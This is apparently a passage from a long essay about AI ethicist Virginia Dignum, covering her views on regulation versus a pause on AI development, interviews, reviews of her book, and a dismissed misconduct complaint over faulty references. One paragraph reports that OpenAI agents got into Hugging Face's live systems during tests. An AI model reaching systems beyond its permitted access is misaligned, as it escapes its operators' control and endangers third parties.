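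Dignum proposed conditions that companies should meet before they make a system available. These include technical requirements for transparency, audits of the organisations that deploy AI, and perhaps proof that users have the necessary expertise. She wrote that we don't let drug companies sell medicines without many tests, or let people drive without a licence. She told Gustafsson that brakes, seat belts and airbags don't prevent anyone from designing an innovative engine. She would also offer rewards, such as tax breaks for energy-efficient systems and an advantage in public procurement for systems that guarantee fairness or transparency.

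At the 2025 forum Dignum went further and said that research had disproved "again and again" the idea that regulation hampers innovation. Poort agreed, arguing that clear rules let companies move faster because they know what the law allows. This is plausible where the law is vague, but too strong as a general claim. Dignum's own comparison with medicines is a counterexample, because drug trials delay new drugs for years. Most people accept the delay because they think safety is worth it, and she could make the same argument for AI.

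Dignum has become less hopeful about global rules. When she joined the UN's advisory body in October 2023, she told Umeå University that it was "very good" that the UN aimed for global governance, and she favoured a network that would build on regional efforts. Joanna Bryson, another speaker at the 2025 forum, warned that powerful interests would probably capture any single global structure, which is another argument for a network. By May 2026 Dignum was writing that UN agencies were too fragile to have any effective authority over multinational companies. She still told the podcast that the most urgent questions need global answers.

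### The case for a pause, and her answer

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures. According to the letter, laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. Since no competitor could safely slow down alone, the pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree. Independent experts would use the time to develop and audit shared safety rules.

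The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave perhaps the best short argument for a pause in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*. He argued that the technology moves very fast and governments move slowly, so a pause would let regulation catch up. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of today's AI methods, explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed the letter because society needed time to understand these systems and build protections.

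The letter divided AI's critics, as Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported. Dignum opposed it. In *Why We Shouldn’t Pause Research on AI, but Instead Prioritize Multidisciplinary Research*, Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues (2023) argued for stronger governance and for public research that combines the humanities and social sciences with engineering. They wanted to address AI's actual effects "rather than causing alarm about theoretical risks" from superintelligence or AGI.

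Dignum's argument addresses the concerns behind the letter better than it addresses the letter's proposal. The letter explicitly said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It also asked for new regulators, audits, legal liability for harm and public research funding, much of which Dignum wants too. The disagreement is about whether governance can work while laboratories keep training larger models.

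Dignum's side has a good practical argument against a halt. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. More recently, Anthropic has argued for a slowdown, and a commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that the company has no plan for ending one. It asks what safety research would have to achieve before work could resume, and who would check.

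The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, partly meets that objection. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute counts more than 130,000 signatures. The Decoder reported that Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

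It isn't clear whether Dignum signed either text, though signing the first would be odd, since she co-wrote a reply against it. The second is closer to her views than one might expect. Its requirement of public support is much like the democratic mandate she wanted the Pope to demand, and its rule that nobody may proceed until a product is shown to be safe is how medicines are regulated.

Dignum's 2023 proposal would let a company build a system but require it to meet conditions before making it available, while the 2025 statement would stop developers earlier. Checks before release are enough if AI does damage only when people use it, but they come too late if a system can do damage while its makers are still testing it. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's live systems did so during tests, which supports the case for the statement.

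### Can she refuse to build and also refuse to pause?

Dignum says that people can choose not to build AI. In her May 2026 essay, she writes that "no" is a legitimate answer, as are moratoriums and prohibitions "in specific domains". So she accepts a halt when a society decides democratically against a particular kind of system. This is mostly consistent with her opposition in 2023 to the best-known proposal to stop building some AI, because she objected to a general pause and to the fear of superintelligence behind it.

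Her position is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which belong to no domain. Parliament could forbid the use of chatbots for medical advice, but the model would still exist because it has other uses, such as summarising newspapers. The option of not building therefore has to apply to the model itself, and her essay gives no test for when to choose that option. In July 2026 she wrote in her newsletter that setting a pace for AI doesn't give it a direction. That is true, but people need time to agree on a direction, and she had included pace in question zero only two months earlier.

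Supporters of a pause can also use her premise against her. They point out in their letter that society has already halted work on human cloning and on changing the human germline, the genes that parents pass on, which are among the best examples of technologies that turned out not to be inevitable.

Dignum knew in 2023 that rules might fall behind. She cited a European Commission study of gene technology, which found that laws create legal uncertainty when they can't keep pace with science. The AI Act has some defences against this. Alex Moltzau, who works in the Commission's AI Office and spoke in a personal capacity at the 2025 forum, described a scientific panel that can raise an alert about a general-purpose model even if it doesn't fit the explicit requirements. But the Commission was still recruiting the panel's members two years after the vote that Dignum welcomed. The delay is awkward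 for both sides, because the rules came slowly and a six-month pause would have ended long before they were ready.

Dignum herself raises the most serious doubt about rules. In *On Magnifica Humanitas* she writes that governments depend economically on the big technology companies and fear being left behind, so regulation may become "an exercise in legitimation" that only looks like control. Her remedy is for governments to stop being passive. But weak governments are no reason to prefer rules to a moratorium, since they would fail to enforce either. A government brave enough to enforce her audits could also enforce a halt, and would then have to decide whether the systems are dangerous before anyone uses them.

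## How journalists and experts have received her

Dignum's interviewers seldom raise objections like these. The few book reviewers have examined her arguments more critically. In 2026, a complainant asked Sweden's research misconduct board to investigate the book.

### Explainer, counterweight and advocate

Journalists first came to Dignum for explanations. Politico quoted her in April 2018 on what companies should disclose about their algorithms, and a few years later RISE asked her what responsible AI would mean for Sweden. As recently as July 2026, Kevin Maloney, host of the Carnegie Council podcast, asked her to explain AI to listeners who aren't computer scientists and "don't work at Anthropic".

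Since the book came out, interviewers have also wanted her to respond to AI companies. Maloney asked her about the "talking points" of AI executives, who he said had promised a few years ago to cure cancer and democratise education but now talk about national interest and a contest of civilisations. Dignum said she doubted that they cared much about Western civilisation. She thought they reasoned that whatever benefits people as important as them must benefit everyone else. The reporters who asked her in September about AI "taking control" also wanted her to respond to people from the leading laboratories.

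Serving as a counterweight to AI companies has a drawback for Dignum, because it ties her commentary to whatever they said that week. She told Maloney that treating AI as the property of Big Tech is a problem, since universities and non-profit groups also make significant contributions to generative AI. But most of the news they discussed in that hour was about OpenAI, Anthropic and their money.

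Dignum is an advocate as well as a professor. Tech Policy Press, which publishes her articles, introduces her as a leading voice in global AI policy who advises governments, UNESCO, the OECD, the EU and the UN. An interviewer who presents her only as a professor leaves out that she helped write the EU's ethics guidelines and has a position to defend. That doesn't make her wrong about regulation, but it raises the question of whether the guidelines changed what companies do.

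Maloney, who hosted Dignum for an interview, called her book excellent, recommended it to everybody and told listeners that the conversation was one of his recent favourites. Some of his questions were arguments for her position, and after one he admitted, "That was not a question." He also compared AI to nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, when people spoke of the weapons as inevitable and elected officials didn't understand them. Dignum agreed. A sceptical host might have added that states did later limit those weapons by treaty, which supports her case, but only after they had built thousands of them.

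In one answer, Dignum called AI investment a pyramid scheme. She also recalled that Eric Schmidt, "at the time CEO" of Google, had said a couple of years earlier that the climate problem was too big for people and that AI would have to solve it, though Schmidt had stepped down as CEO in 2011. Maloney replied that there was "so much to unpack there" and then praised the book. He came closest to pressing her when he asked whether the Vatican might have dealt with Anthropic for pragmatic reasons, as "the best of a bad bunch", and she doubted that it was the best.

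The programme is a conversation about guests' values and begins with how they acquired them, so the lack of cross-examination is unsurprising. But as a result, listeners heard her strongest claims without hearing how she would defend them.

### Promotion and independent coverage

Much of the praise for Dignum comes from organisations with an interest in her success. On 4 March 2026 Umeå University, her employer, called her one of the world's leading researchers in responsible AI and said that her book, published two weeks earlier, had already received international attention. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which funds her work, describes her as an influential voice in AI ethics "in Sweden and abroad". Her appointments in Brussels and at the UN do suggest that both descriptions are fair.

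Praise quoted by the book's sellers calls for the same caution. The Norwegian bookseller Akademika prints endorsements from Francesca Rossi of IBM and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. Publishers collect such endorsements to promote a book and print only favourable ones. Akademika also uses the last sentence of the Kirkus review, with its "nuanced, hopeful vision", as a headline. The distributor Ingram Academic quotes Andrew Robinson's independent review in the journal Nature, which called the book a "stimulating analysis", but distributors choose quotations that help sell a book.

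### Reviews of *The AI Paradox*

The book has had few independent reviews. The fullest is Tarnoff's (2026) essay for The Nation, *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* Brian Clegg reviewed the book in February on a blog about popular science books, and Kirkus Reviews gave it a short, favourable notice. Tarnoff and Clegg are writers rather than AI researchers, so their reviews show how the book fares with informed general readers but are weak evidence of its standing among Dignum's peers.

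The reviewers mostly like the format. Tarnoff finds that not all the paradoxes are especially contradictory, but thinks that together they give a general reader a truer sense of the subject's depth. Clegg doesn't see the regulation paradox, which is essentially that responsible innovation needs regulation, as a paradox. He has a point, since the claim is surprising only to someone who already believes that regulation stops innovation. He gave the book four stars for its ideas, but complained that it reads like a government report and thinks Dignum should have written it with a professional author.

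Clegg and Kirkus accept her central thesis almost without argument. Kirkus calls the book a "reassuring counterpoint" to fears that AI will overwhelm society. Clegg agrees that AI will never be a substitute for human abilities, because it is "purely data driven" and lacks understanding and empathy. But Dignum complains that people forget the kinds of AI that don't depend on data, so Clegg's description repeats the narrow picture she wants to correct.

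Only Tarnoff disputes the thesis. He places Dignum in a tradition of humanist critics that includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that the human mind is nothing like a machine. In the book, she compares expecting human-level AI with expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. Tarnoff thinks her confidence would have been easier to sustain a decade ago. He writes that researchers now disagree about whether language models can reason with concepts, partly over facts and partly over what words like "reasoning" mean. He adds that this dispute is more than a fight between truth-tellers and OpenAI's marketing department.

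Tarnoff also thinks Dignum misreads *Frankenstein*. She calls language models "a cognitive Frankenstein's monster" because they stitch together fragments of human language without understanding them. But the monster in Mary Shelley's novel thinks, feels and plots. He teaches himself to read, loves *Paradise Lost* and kills out of resentment at the scientist who abandoned him. Tarnoff uses the same comparison to argue against her, saying that people made language models out of human material, yet the models are still alien to them.

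Tarnoff's most important objection is to Dignum's comparison of today's AI to a car without brakes or seat belts. A mechanic can open a car and see how it works, he answers, but even the makers of a language model can't say precisely why it gives a particular answer. So people may fail to understand or control a thing they have made. In the book, Dignum writes that "Since we build it, we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices." Tarnoff's objection counts against the claim that we control what we build, but not the claim that we are responsible for it, since people can be responsible for things they don't fully control, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites someone.

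Dignum can't dismiss this objection as hype, because Tarnoff says he doesn't worry about AI killing us all, and he criticises the industry for wanting to replace as many workers as it can. A better reply would be the comparison Robinson picked out in Nature, in which governments scrutinise technology companies as rigorously as drug companies. A medicine is a better model than a car for an opaque technology, because regulators can test a drug on patients and approve it before anyone fully understands how it works.

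Clegg and Tarnoff both find the book weak on remedies, but for different reasons. Clegg says it is much stronger on problems than on solutions, and that its solutions rely on international bodies that seem incapable of much action. He quotes a passage that calls for "a balanced approach, combining top-down and bottom-up strategies" and concludes, "A practical roadmap it isn't." Tarnoff describes Dignum's hope that government, industry and civil society will negotiate good rules as a faith in managed capitalism that "feels distinctly European". He asks what struggle it would take to make the technology giants submit to such a process, given how hard they are fighting EU regulators. He would rather restrict AI to certain spheres and functions, at least for now.

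By May 2026 Dignum had moved somewhat closer to both reviewers. In her essay on the Pope's encyclical, she called the UN's agencies too fragile to control multinational companies. She also accepted prohibitions in specific domains, which is close to Tarnoff's idea of containment. She and Tarnoff still differ on the aim. In the book, she recommends regulation partly because it builds trust and so speeds adoption, whereas Tarnoff thinks it unwise to help the industry make language models indispensable.

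Some reviewers complain about what the book leaves out. Kirkus notes that it gives less attention to government funding and to the "AI winters", when investors withdrew after overblown promises. The limited coverage of AI winters is surprising, since Dignum worked through one and often mentions it. Clegg found one mention of Claude, none of its maker Anthropic and none of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. The omission of Anthropic soon made the book look dated, because within months interviewers were asking Dignum about that company in particular. Clegg also corrects her description of Ada Lovelace as the first programmer, since Charles Babbage had written algorithms for his Analytical Engine before her.

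### The misconduct complaint

Npof, Sweden's national board for assessing research misconduct, dismissed a complaint about *The AI Paradox*, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (21 September 2026).

The complainant gave six examples of notes that cited nonexistent sources, and alleged that AI had invented them. The complaint also pointed to chapters that AI had allegedly generated. Dignum responded in the Swedish daily Dagens Nyheter, and PCh24.pl relayed her response from the Polish Press Agency on 25 August. She said that LaTeX, a typesetting program also used to manage references, had converted entries incorrectly, and that AI had not made them up. She later told Retraction Watch that the errors were "ordinary editing mistakes".

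Dignum said she hadn't let AI write the text of the book. Her native language is Portuguese, and she had used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to polish her English, sometimes asking whether a sentence was clear enough. When the newspaper asked how much of the text AI had corrected, she said it might be a few sentences in each chapter, and at most 10%, though she hadn't counted. A few sentences in each of eight chapters would fill two or three pages, while 10% of the book is more than 20 pages, so the larger figure is probably a cautious upper limit.

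PCh24.pl's headline called Dignum the Swedish version of Barbara Mróz-Gorgoń, a Polish government representative who had received 200,000 zlotys of public money for an error-filled report made largely with AI. The article itself was fairer and included Dignum's denials. It also quoted Jonas Jeppson, the head of Npof's secretariat, who declined to discuss an open case but said the board was seeing more cases involving irregular references.

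Dignum's explanation that software garbled the six references is easy to test. If it is true, she should be able to name a real work with a similar title, author or date for each one. No such works would exist if a chatbot had invented the references, so a corrected list would settle the matter better than the dismissal can.

A board may dismiss a complaint because it falls outside the board's remit, or because the board has examined the references and concluded that the author made honest mistakes. Only the second would clear an author on the facts. Npof has rejected a case about AI-generated text on grounds of scope before, according to Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026). That case concerned another professor, who regretted what had happened, sent in a revised report and gave up the fee. It shows that Npof can reject a complaint even when the person concerned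 admits a failure, but it does not show why the board dismissed the complaint against Dignum.

In May 2025, Denmark's research misconduct board ruled on the facts of a similar case. It found that Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, had committed misconduct by using generative AI to insert fictitious passages and references into a research manuscript, University Post reported. Npof made no such finding against Dignum, who wrote her book for general readers.

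The case affects how far readers can rely on the book's notes. Dignum accepts that there were errors, and a factual claim that rests on a faulty note lacks support until someone finds the source she meant. Her main arguments don't depend on those notes. Readers can judge for themselves whether people could choose not to build a system, or whether a welfare office should answer for the software it uses. A chatbot's help with the English wouldn't make either argument better or worse. Clegg's complaint about bureaucratic prose isn't evidence of AI writing, since officials wrote that way long before chatbots existed.

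The case matters more for her standing as an authority on responsible use. The complainant argued that someone in her position should be especially careful with such tools, which is consistent with her own principle. She told The Good Robot that people mustn't hide behind "sorry, the system says so", and that applies to LaTeX as much as to ChatGPT. Explaining how software caused an error doesn't amount to hiding behind it, but she was still responsible for checking the references. She had also presented the slow work of writing a book as an answer to the growing mass of easily produced text. Proof that chatbots had written whole chapters would have undermined that claim, but the help she describes is closer to what a copy-editor does for an author working in a second language.

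The accusation doesn't seem to have stopped journalists from contacting her. They asked her about AI "taking control" in September, after newspapers had reported the complaint and before Retraction Watch reported its dismissal.
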